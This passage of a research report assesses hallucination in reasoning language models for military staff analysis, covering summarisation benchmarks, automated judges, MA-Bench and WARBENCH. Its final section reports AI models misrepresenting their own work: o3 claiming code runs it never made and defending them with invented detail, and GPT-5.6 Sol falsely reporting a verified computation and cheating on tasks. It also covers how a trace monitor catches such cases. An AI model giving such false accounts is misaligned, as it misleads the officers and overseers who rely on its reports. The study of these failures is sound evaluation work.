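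Vectara's detector, a separate model called HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the passage. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that do. Refusals don't count towards the rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of passages each model summarised.

The rate measures departures from the text, regardless of how much harm they do. "The route is probably closed" breaks the prompt's rules just as "engineers confirmed the closure" does. The rate also counts summaries that contain departures, rather than individual claims, so a model that writes longer summaries tends to score worse even if its claims are just as reliable.

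### R1, V3 and later models

Vectara's first document set had about 1,000 passages, many of them short news items. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared two reasoning models, R1 and o1, with ordinary models from the same developers. It scored the summaries with HHEM and with pairs of general-purpose language models, using Google's FACTS method for the latter.

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
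|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

R1 had a higher hallucination rate than V3 under every judge, nearly four times as high with HHEM and about one and a half times as high with the language models. The judges also rank o1 and GPT-4o differently, but this probably means little, since half a percentage point is five summaries in a thousand. HHEM's gap between R1 and V3 is about 104 summaries in a thousand, far too many to be chance.

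Vectara later published two more pairs, scored by HHEM. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 1.3 per cent, against 1.8 per cent for its thinking version. Qwen 2.5 32B had a rate of 3.0 per cent, against 16.1 per cent for an early version of QwQ. The reasoning model did worse in all four pairs, by a wide margin in two and by less than a percentage point in the others. R1 and QwQ look like the exceptions among reasoning models of the time. Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025) reported that closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had the lowest rates in Vectara's testing. By August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gave o3-mini at high effort a rate of 0.8 per cent.

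In late 2025 Vectara replaced the documents because the leading models' scores had become too similar. The new set has more than 7,700 passages of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex, like an extract from a processor's reference manual. Rates of added claims rose, and they were higher for complex passages and generally for longer ones. An operation order with its annexes is both long and technical, so the new rates are probably a better guide for a military staff than the old ones.

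On this set, R1 was above 10 per cent, as were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, all of which Vectara groups as "thinking models". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, was not far behind. Developers have since replaced most of these models. The results show that a strong reasoning model can summarise poorly, but they compare different products rather than one model's answers with thinking on and off. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the evidence on false facts.

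Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest case of a model that does well on recall but poorly on summaries. It took the lead on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of recall, in the same season that Vectara measured a fabrication rate of 13.6 per cent in its summaries, which put it outside the best 25 models. A buyer should therefore not assume that a model with a good recall score will summarise accurately. That includes Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate of 4 per cent on AA-Omniscience shows that it rarely guesses on knowledge questions. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about a colonel's career may still add claims to a patrol report it is given. AA-Omniscience supplies no document, so the 4 per cent doesn't measure how often Argon would do this.

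### Whether reasoning models add inferences

One explanation for R1's results is that a reasoning model works out what the text implies and then includes the implication in the summary. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* tested something close to this. The company put R1's reasoning for each summary into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it. If R1's reasoning caused its additions, V3 should have begun to make them too. Instead, V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9 to 3.3 per cent. When V3 was told only to think step by step, the rate was 1.5 per cent.

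This is fairly good evidence that R1's traces don't by themselves cause additions in a summary, and that some reasoning can help prevent them. R1's training could still be a cause, though Vectara offers this only as a hypothesis. V3 may have ignored additions in the trace that R1 would have copied, or R1 may have learned to write more freely after finishing the trace.

The company calls what R1 does "overhelping". When a line mentioned the programme *Weekly Idol* and its hosts, R1 described it as a South Korean show, which is correct but not in the text. It called the film *Rio* animated. When a news item described plants in "an elaborate grow house", R1 wrote that police had found cannabis. It also used the name COVID-19 for a disease that the passage had not named.

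Five people then reviewed both models' summaries of 50 passages. They called an addition benign if general knowledge, common sense or logic supported it and a reader would accept it.

| Model | No hallucination | Benign hallucination | Other hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 31 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more summaries with a hallucination than V3. Benign cases made up 26 of that difference, so the models were almost level on hallucinations that readers would object to. Vectara chose only passages where HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's, so these counts can't be turned into overall rates. Vectara also warns that the selection may have inflated the benign share. Still, the counts support the idea that R1's extra hallucinations are mostly harmless-looking additions.

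Most of the published examples, though, are background facts from memory ("South Korean", "animated" and "COVID-19") rather than inferences. Only "cannabis" looks much like a conclusion drawn from the passage, and even that takes some knowledge of what people grow in such places.

A military reader should be wary of the word "benign". The reviewers could easily look up where *Weekly Idol* is made, but an encyclopedia can't show what a patrol saw. If the patrol reports tracked vehicles in a wood and the model writes "tanks", it has done much the same thing as in the cannabis example. The vehicles might be troop carriers or recovery vehicles, and the commander may move anti-tank weapons because of the substituted word.

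*HalluWorld* provides better evidence about inference, comparing the same models with thinking on and off. Thinking reduced errors on questions about what the model had observed but increased errors on questions about cause and effect.

| Model | Observation errors, thinking off → on | Causal errors, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% |

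The researchers suggest that a model can answer a question about an observation by reading carefully, but must simulate what happens next to answer a causal question, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to invent the steps in between. They have not tested that explanation separately. The benchmark also asks for the causal answer, so the results don't show how often a model would add one unprompted to a summary. Still, the pattern fits the bridge example, where thinking should make the model less likely to misread the date of the damage and perhaps more likely to misjudge how the damage affected the route.

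Adding inferences does not explain well why reasoning models hallucinate in summaries. R1 mostly added facts it already knew, and feeding its reasoning to another model did not reproduce the problem. A narrower concern about causal claims remains, and it matters more to an intelligence section than to someone summarising the news.

### FaithJudge and the trouble with automatic judges

All of these results depend on automatic judges, except those from the 50 reviewed passages. Vectara used those passages to compare its detector, HHEM, with language models acting as judges. HHEM agreed with the reviewers on 88 per cent of R1's summaries and 70 per cent of V3's. A language model that was simply asked whether a summary contained hallucinations agreed with them on 14 per cent of R1's summaries and 63 per cent of V3's.

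The language models missed most benign additions, which made up most of what R1 added. This is probably why the FACTS judges found such a small gap between R1 and V3.

HHEM's high figure is less impressive given that the reviewers had found hallucinations in 46 of the 50 R1 summaries. Flagging every summary would have matched their judgments 92 per cent of the time. On V3's summaries, flagging none would have scored 62 per cent, about the same as the language models. Vectara also sells HHEM and had used it to pick the passages.

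Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Vectara, ran a larger check in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries a judge catches and the share of good ones it passes. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Averaged over four datasets, the open version of HHEM scored 65.8 per cent on whole summaries, and the best language-model judge scored 77.4 per cent. (Vectara's current leaderboard uses a commercial version.) On the hardest dataset, whose passages the researchers had chosen because detectors disagreed about them, no ordinary judge scored above 68.8 per cent.

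Their remedy, FaithJudge, gives a judging model other summaries of the same passage in which people have marked the hallucinations. With nine of these as examples, o3-mini at high reasoning effort scored 84.0 per cent on the hard dataset.

| What people decided | Judge passed it | Judge flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the passage | 176 | 27 |
| Benign addition | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
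| Unwanted addition or contradiction | 74 | 322 |

FaithJudge caught 81 per cent of the unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the clean summaries. It missed most of the benign additions. When the researchers let it use "benign" as a separate label, it applied that label to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries.

Errors like these squeeze the differences between models. Leaving the benign and questionable cases aside, if *p* is the true share of bad summaries, then:

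Measured rate = 0.81 × *p* + 0.13 × (1 − *p*)

A model with a true rate of 5 per cent would have a measured rate of about 17 per cent, and one with a true rate of 10 per cent would have a measured rate of about 20, so a model that is twice as bad would look only slightly worse. The distortion must be smaller on easier documents, because some models score well below 13 per cent on FaithJudge's own leaderboard.

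Reasoning models also rank differently on that leaderboard. In the selection of results on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rate of 6.65 per cent and a later version of R1 has 9.78, both lower than GPT-4.1 at 11.94 and GPT-4o at 15.85. The reasoning model o3-mini, which did very well on Vectara's old leaderboard, has 12.52 per cent at high effort. A product's ranking evidently depends on the judge and the documents as well as on the model, so a difference of a few points isn't a good enough reason for a staff to choose one product over another.

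### Instructions and formats that keep inference visible

Vectara's prompt already forbids inference, but several leading models still had rates above 10 per cent. The prompt may have prevented many more additions, but Vectara changed the prompt and the documents together, so comparing the old and new rates won't show how much the prompt helped. A staff also doesn't want to forbid inference altogether, because the commander needs to know that the route is probably closed.

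A more useful format gives the inference a place of its own. For the bridge, the model would fill in a form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reported | The bridge was damaged on 4 June. |
| Exact words of the source | Patrol report 3: "bridge damaged 4 June" |
| Judgment | The route is probably closed. |
| Basis and assumptions | It is the route's only bridge. Assumes damage serious enough to stop traffic and no way round. |
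| Added from outside the documents | None |
| Not known | Extent of the damage; whether engineers have inspected it |

A simple program can check, without using another model, that the quoted words appear in patrol report 3, but it can't check that they support the claim. When GPT-5.2 cited sources with web search, the more common failure was that the source did not support the claim. Here the quotation is directly under the claim, so an officer can see in a few seconds that "bridge damaged 4 June" does not mean the route is closed.

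The evidence for this format is indirect, because neither Vectara's test nor FaithJudge requires a model to label its inferences. A model could also mislabel an inference, for example by putting "the route is closed" under "Reported". There is more evidence about how to check the result. When Vectara told a judging model to check each summary sentence by sentence, the judge's agreement with people rose from 17 to 78 per cent on R1's summaries. It fell from 67 to 62 per cent on V3's, because the judge became too strict. For a target file, the gain seems to outweigh the loss.

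FaithJudge's marked examples also raised o3-mini's best score on the hard dataset from 68.8 to 84.0 per cent, but people first have to mark several summaries of the same document. That might be worth doing for a division's order that twenty sections will summarise, but it isn't worth it for a patrol report that one officer will read once.

A model's statement that it kept to the source is a poor substitute for these checks. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of unfaithful summaries, has a separate category for cases where the model explicitly aims to be faithful in its reasoning but then writes an unfaithful summary.

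A staff also needs a rule for what to do when a check finds an unsupported claim. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A headquarters could similarly return any summary with an unsupported entry under "Reported". It would also have to keep the labels attached when another section copies a line into a planning brief, where "probably closed" can easily become "closed".

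## Multi-step staff analysis and what reasoning gains there

Staff analysis requires combining information from several documents, not just summarizing each one accurately. Suppose the order for a river crossing requires all 400 of the brigade's vehicles to be on the far bank before dawn, the movement table allows 30 vehicles an hour over the bridge, and a third document gives nine hours of darkness. Only 270 vehicles can cross in the dark. None of the three documents states that the other 130 will cross in daylight, so the staff has to work it out from the combined figures. Now suppose the engineers' annex gives the rate as 45 an hour, which would get the whole brigade across in time. Someone has to notice that the annex and the movement table disagree and find out which is right. A model that uses 45 without mentioning the conflict presents a disputed figure as fact.

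The case for reasoning models in staff work rests on problems like this one. A model that answers at once has to find, combine and compare the figures without writing anything down. A reasoning trace lets it take one step at a time and record the results. The advantage should grow with the number of steps and almost vanish when only a single fact is needed. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), drawing on an earlier benchmark, similarly reports that extra reasoning generally helps with arithmetic, formal logic, algorithms and strategic games but does little for simple factual retrieval and sometimes makes it worse.

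### Gains on problems with many pieces

Counting items scattered through a text is about the simplest multi-step analysis task. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports results for 12 groups of models with and without thinking. Thinking can be turned on or off in most of the models, so the comparison is largely between two modes of the same model. In short passages, median accuracy without thinking was 100 per cent for three items, 30 per cent for ten and zero for twenty. With thinking, the models stayed accurate over a wider range of counts but still got worse when a long text contained many items.

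That decline is what one would expect if small errors accumulate. If a model has to find *N* items and each step fails independently with probability *γ*, then:

Probability of a correct count ≈ (1 − *γ*)^*N*

A model that counts twenty items one step at a time, with a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step, gets the correct count 82 per cent of the time. If the failure rate is 5 per cent, that falls to 36 per cent. An intelligence section sets the same task when it asks how many separate tank sightings appear in a week of patrol reports. If the model answers nine when the reports contain twelve, it has put a false number into the assessment, even though every sighting it counted was real.

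Gains on questions about long documents are smaller. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) compares models that read page images with thinking off and with a budget of about 8,000 reasoning tokens. Two small Qwen models gained 5.2 and 6.4 percentage points when they received every page, but 4.1 and 2.0 points when a search step had first selected the likely pages. Anthropic's Sonnet gained about four points either way. The Qwen models probably gained more with whole documents because they had more searching to do. A staff that gives a model a complete order with its annexes may therefore gain more from turning thinking on than a staff whose software first selects a few paragraphs.

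Thinking also makes the order of the documents matter less. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Without thinking, the smallest model's accuracy varied by as much as 9.8 points, while the largest models' accuracy mostly varied by less than five. Li, Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position effects. However, DeepSeek-V4 scored lower on multiple-choice questions with thinking than without, which they attribute to overthinking simple questions.

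Each of these tests has an answer key. A mission analysis doesn't, because two good staffs can write different ones from the same order.

### How MA-Bench grades a mission analysis

The closest public test to this work is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026), which uses ten fictional crises set in real countries with real geography. Each crisis comes as a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as an intelligence summary, orders of battle, legal annexes and the commander's initial guidance. The packets run from roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. Some reports are marked as unconfirmed, and some figures differ between sources.

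The model has to turn the packet into a brief of no more than 3,000 words, covering twelve parts of mission analysis. It must use only the packet, cite a document for each point, and separate assumptions from facts. In one scenario, called Gulf Guardian, the United States declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, after Russia and China have vetoed a United Nations resolution. The President also wants plans for regime change, but only as plans. A good brief explains that planning for regime change could discredit the mission to protect civilians, and keeps the two tasks apart.

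Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for the ten scenarios: 1,100 describe something a brief should contain, and 157 describe a specific mistake it should avoid. A critically important requirement is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. A mistake subtracts 5 points, or 9 if it is critical.

Score = (points for requirements met − points for wrong moves made) / points available for all requirements

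In a scenario with three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one critical wrong move, a brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the wrong move scores 14/16, or 0.875. One that meets all three but makes the wrong move scores 7/16, or about 0.44.

Wrong moves affect the score much less in the real scenarios than in this example. Across all ten scenarios, the requirements add up to 7,196 points and the wrong moves to 1,085, so a model that made every listed wrong move would lose only about 0.15. Models make about four per brief, which lowers their scores by around 0.04. The score therefore mainly measures how much a brief covers, and a staff worried about fabrication would learn more from the count of wrong moves.

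The judge is GPT-5.6 at high reasoning effort. It compares each brief with a list of items and their correct answers, without access to the packet. To check the judge, four planners with joint military education credentials graded 190 items from ten briefs. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.42 among the planners, and 0.41 with the judge's grades included. The judge matched the planners' majority view on 78 per cent of the 164 items that had one.

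By this measure the judge is about as good as another planner, but planners often disagree about what a brief says. The check may also slightly overstate how good the judge is, because the researchers used the same sample to choose the judge and its prompt. The ranking of models seems more reliable than any single verdict, since regrading by Gemini 3.1 Pro produced nearly the same order.

### What the briefs left out

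Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right, counting the wrong moves it avoided, and scored 0.574. The table pools results from the sixteen models in the main comparison. Its last column is calculated from the published totals.

| Where the answer comes from | Requirements met | Wrong moves made, as a share of opportunities | Different wrong moves on the list |
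|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% | 35% | 7 |
| Combined from several facts | 49% | 28% | 119 |
| Inferred, stated nowhere | 33% | 21% | 31 |

The models met the fewest requirements where they had to combine information and make inferences, which are the skills reasoning is supposed to improve. They did best on the limits set by higher headquarters, meeting 72 per cent of those requirements, and worst on the information the commander will need for later decisions, at 31 per cent. Current models are still far from making all the judgments an experienced planner would want. These results don't show that reasoning failed to help, since the models might do even worse without it.

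Part of the shortfall comes from the word limit. Removing the limit raised scores by 0.098 on average, and Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.514 to 0.699. Models often leave out points they could have made, or make them after the 3,000th word, where grading stops.

Most failures were omissions. The researchers sorted 31,882 unmet requirements by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations. They classed 60 per cent as left out altogether, 8 per cent as incomplete, 2.5 per cent as put in the wrong section and 1.6 per cent as incorrect or unsupported. They could not classify the remaining 28 per cent this way, and it may include more incorrect content.

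One of Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian shows how a reader can miss an omission. The packet names seven governments that have offered help or agreed to receive Cubans. The brief cites the relevant paragraph three times but refers only to "willing regional partners". Although every citation is genuine, a planner would not know from the brief which embassies to call.

The 1.6 per cent is not a fabrication rate, because it covers only failures to meet a listed requirement. The judge has no packet against which to check anything else in the brief, so the test doesn't measure how many other details are invented. If a model gave the Cuban navy nine patrol boats that appear in no document, and no requirement concerned patrol boats, the brief would lose no points.

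### Uncertain reports that became facts

The 157 wrong moves come closer to measuring fabrication. In the Jagged Anvil scenario, the intelligence summary attributes activity to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence and calls this an assessment, not a finding. Stating the attribution as confirmed in a brief is a critical wrong move because it adds certainty that the documents don't contain, much as "the route is closed" did in the bridge example.

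Models made 27 per cent of the wrong moves open to them, averaging about three to five per brief depending on the model. The rate was 44 per cent on the known-facts step, which all later planning relies on. However, the published totals imply that this figure is based on only 13 different wrong moves, so a few that were easy to fall for could have raised it a lot.

Coverage and caution don't always go together, as five of the models show.

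| Model | Score | Requirements met | Wrong moves per brief | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.574 | 59% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.540 | 55% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 49% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.481 | 51% | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.340 | 36% | 5.0 | 2.4 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same score, but Kimi makes about two more wrong moves per brief. A staff that will check the brief for gaps anyway should probably prefer Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro does poorly on both gaps and wrong moves here, though Google has newer models.

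The wrong-move counts are also the least reliable numbers in the study. The judge agreed with the planners' majority on critical wrong moves only 64 per cent of the time (kappa 0.21). At face value, the planners found a wrong move in about 7 of 42 verdicts and the judge found one in about 19, so the true number per brief could be well below three to five.

Confusing labels may explain some of that gap. On these items, a "pass" means the brief made the mistake, and according to the graders' notes, this reversal caused the low agreement. Before the main grading, the researchers corrected 13 items that were worded the other way round. As with other automatic graders, comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute counts.

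### More effort on the same packets

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran five models at three effort settings.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Change from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.467 | +0.008 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.469 | +0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.338 | 0.393 | 0.417 | +0.079 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.370 | 0.415 | +0.024 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.362 | −0.005 |

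No model's score changed by more than 0.08, and the changes were not always in the same direction. Astra did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. When Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the briefs, three of the five models scored lower at high effort than at low. Sonnet 5 gained the most, but its briefs also grew from about 1,600 to 2,300 words, so it may have met more requirements by writing more.

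Astra's result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that reasoning helps. Astra scored nearly the same at low effort, where it used an average of 24 reasoning tokens (about one sentence), as at high effort, where it used 3,533. This is close to comparing a model with and without a reasoning trace, and it suggests that the trace adds little to a mission analysis.

The format of the brief may explain this, and that explanation doesn't carry over to other tasks. Writing 2,300 words in twelve sections already takes the model through the problem step by step. By the time it proposes decision points, it has written down the tasks, limits and risks, and it can use them much as it would use a reasoning trace. It can't do this when a question requires a one-line answer. Astra is also a reasoning model even at low effort, and MA-Bench has no non-reasoning baseline to compare it with.

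The effect of effort on wrong moves matters more for fabrication, but it is still unknown because the paper reports the effort results only as scores, which don't separate wrong moves from omissions. One critical wrong move lowers the score by about 0.0125 in an average scenario, so Astra's drop of 0.018 from medium to high effort could come from one or two more critical wrong moves per brief or from a few more omissions. The researchers have released every graded brief with its verdicts, so anyone could count the wrong moves. As with factual questions, it would be unwise to assume that more thinking helps.

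The study has no briefs written by people either. A planning team takes a week or more to write one, and the researchers used their experts' time on the requirements, so nobody knows whether a human staff would get 62 or 90 per cent of the items right. With ten scenarios, each model's score also has a margin of about 0.08 either way, which is too wide to tell neighbouring models in the ranking apart.

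Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, a defence contractor. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) note in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that the company partnered with the Pentagon's AI office in 2024 on testing for classified uses. Scale AI has an interest in military demand for language models and for tests of them. However, the results are not favourable to the models, and outsiders can check those results against the released material.

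### Other military tests

Direct military comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models are scarce. CSIS argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* that even the better evaluation efforts mostly reflect commercial work such as coding and summarising. The clearest exception is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models with reasoning off and on in 136 tactical scenarios. The scenarios were built from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and people removed. The study scored decision quality from 0 to 1, covering targets, forces, timing and the protection of friendly troops, and measured legal compliance as the share of decisions that respected the law of armed conflict.

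| Model | Decision quality, off → on | Legal compliance, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 92.0% → 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 → 0.82 | 88.5% → 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 → 0.79 | 85.0% → 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 → 0.72 | 79.0% → 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 → 0.20 | 38.5% → 42.4% |

All five models improved on both measures, but decision quality rose by only 0.02 on average and compliance by 3.8 points. The small gain in decision quality fits the MA-Bench results. With reasoning on, models wrote out legal checks before recommending a strike, such as confirming that the target was not a protected site. This could plausibly prevent some violations.

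The paper adds that the written checks reduced violations even when they did not fundamentally change the tactical choice. This result is harder to interpret because the judges, three language models working from experts' checklists, may have given credit for the written check as well as for the decision. Two of the judges were also among the five models tested. The paper describes the reasoning condition inconsistently, as a built-in mode in one place and as a prompt in another.

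WARBENCH doesn't count fabrications, but one of its stress tests resembles the problem of the two crossing rates. When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical data with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources, Opus 4.6's decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing 40 per cent of the information lowered it only to 0.74. Models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction. A reasoning trace ought to help here, but the published results don't compare the two modes on contradictory reports.

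In early 2026, Boyce and colleagues had faculty panels at the US Army War College give four commercial models the college's oral examination by voice, and all four passed. ChatGPT made up a reference to the college's curriculum, which it had never been given, and described an outdated acquisition process as current. Claude refused to claim military service it had not performed. The study shows that an expert panel can pass a model that fabricates during the exam, though the examiners knew they were questioning machines and the study didn't compare reasoning settings.

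*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides operational planning between several agents, including one that explores routes, one that assesses the situation and one that writes the plan, and checks hard constraints before execution. In simulation, the full system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent over a language model that planned in a single step. The comparison is between two ways of organising the work, so the gain could come entirely from the checks and the division of labour rather than from reasoning training. An experiment in Small Wars Journal found that AI sped up the text-heavy parts of mission analysis, but people still had to check the results for realism.

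### Deciding which reports to believe

An analyst also has to judge whether a report is true, which none of these planning tests measures directly. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked eight models to classify 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half deceptive, using three differently worded prompts, for 4,800 judgments in all. They mainly studied truth bias, the tendency to believe a statement whether or not it is true, measured as the share of reviews a model called truthful. Reasoning models called 59 per cent of the reviews truthful on average, against 71 per cent for ordinary models from the same companies.

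The average hides a large exception. In the table, the accuracy figures are averages over the three prompts.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Reviews called truthful | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 90.8% → 54.5% | 57.2% → 69.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.8% → 44.8% | 58.8% → 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 55.3% → 78.7% | 52.3% → 56.7% |

DeepSeek's R1 was much more likely than V3 to accept deceptive reviews as genuine. With the neutral prompt, it detected only about 10 per cent of them, compared with about 44 per cent for V3. All three reasoning models were still more accurate overall than their non-reasoning counterparts, but R1's gain over V3 was small and came mostly from one prompt.

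A model can also be too sceptical. Half the reviews were honest, so a perfect judge would call 50 per cent truthful. When the prompt warned that a text might be deceptive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called only 29 per cent truthful, and its accuracy implies that it accepted fewer than four in ten of the honest reviews. An intelligence section that used it this way would reject most of its good reports.

Barkett and colleagues don't claim that reasoning caused the difference, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Also, a hotel review can be judged only by its wording, while an analyst judging a patrol report would consider who wrote it, what they could see from their position and whether another report agrees.

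*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), by contrast, reports that asking models to generate reasoning about trial testimony made all of them worse at detecting deception. The models consistently took specific detail as a sign of truth, which it often is, but competent deceivers know to include it.

Models can also give up a correct judgment when someone pushes back. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning and ordinary models from three laboratories and finds that yielding to pressure lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points. Reasoning models yielded about as much as ordinary ones.

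*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) is more favourable, finding that reasoning reduces this kind of agreement in final decisions. It also finds that models defer more to an authority than to an ordinary user, and more on subjective questions than on objective ones. The remark about the commander's preferred crossing site carries both risks, since it invokes an authority on a subjective question.

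Reasoning models may be especially prone to fabrication when analysing imagery. In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues found that models that reasoned at length were more likely to fabricate plausible details when pictures were incomplete or misleading. If the same holds for reconnaissance photographs, a model that thinks longer about a vehicle half hidden under trees could confidently give an identification that the picture doesn't support.

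## False accounts of the model's own work and reasons

Reasoning models sometimes produce reports of searches, calculations or reading that never took place, and their reasoning traces can leave out whatever determined the answer. An officer can check a vehicle identification by looking at the photograph again, but the photograph won't show whether the model's reported comparison with a recognition database took place. Both failures are easy to miss in staff work, because a section chief who reads "checked against the engineers' database" has little reason to check again.

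### Reports of work that never happened

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found that an early version of o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so (*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, 2025). When users questioned these claims, the model tended to defend them with more invented detail. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its non-reasoning models.

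One suggested cause of these false accounts is specific to reasoning models. The system discarded each reasoning trace before the user's next message, so a model asked how it had reached an earlier figure could no longer read the reasoning behind it. It could either admit this or make up an account. A staff officer who asks "how did you get that?" may therefore prompt a new fabrication.

OpenAI later confirmed that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, and invented prior experiences. The company calls this deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. The definition doesn't require evidence of intent, so OpenAI's deception rates are fabrication rates as this report uses the term. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking on three kinds of task that the models could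 not properly complete.

| Test | Obstacle | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A blocked step, such as missing network access | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing | Search tools disabled or returning errors | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts | The image removed | 87% | 9% |

The test in the last row resembles receiving an order whose map overlay failed to attach. In nearly nine cases out of ten, o3 responded as though it had the missing image.

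The improvement is large, but OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on the same kinds of problem. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, with blocked code, broken tools or missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. The results show that a developer can greatly reduce false reports in situations it trains for, but they are weaker evidence about other situations. On AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built, the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised as such rose only from 44 to 53 per cent.

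These results are also relevant to the argument that reasoning training causes fabrication. Both models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but the one that was also rewarded for admitting failure made far fewer false reports. This suggests that the reward needs fixing, although the two models differ in other ways.

False reports were much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over the traces from a large, representative set of conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's. At the lower rate, a headquarters that put 500 questions a day to the model would get about ten flagged responses a day. In a separate check, 81 per cent of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84 per cent of the deceptive conversations. But the monitor relies on the trace, so it is likely to miss false reports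 that the trace doesn't reveal.

### False reports in the 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by replaying past ChatGPT conversations and having each model write a new final reply. Sol misrepresented completed work about 30 per cent less often. However, OpenAI tested several kinds of misbehaviour at a lenient 10 per cent significance level without correcting for the number of tests. Its simulated rates also typically differed from real ones by a factor of 1.5, which is larger than the difference between the two models, a factor of about 1.4. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of this error, so the improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

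OpenAI observed Sol cheating on tasks and fabricating research results during internal use, where staff often ran it at its highest reasoning efforts. In one case, Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not been. The script had assigned the known target value to the result instead of deriving it from the integral. A logistics estimate could go wrong in the same way. If an order requires fuel for 400 vehicles, a model could write a calculation that starts from the required figure and then report that the stocks are sufficient.

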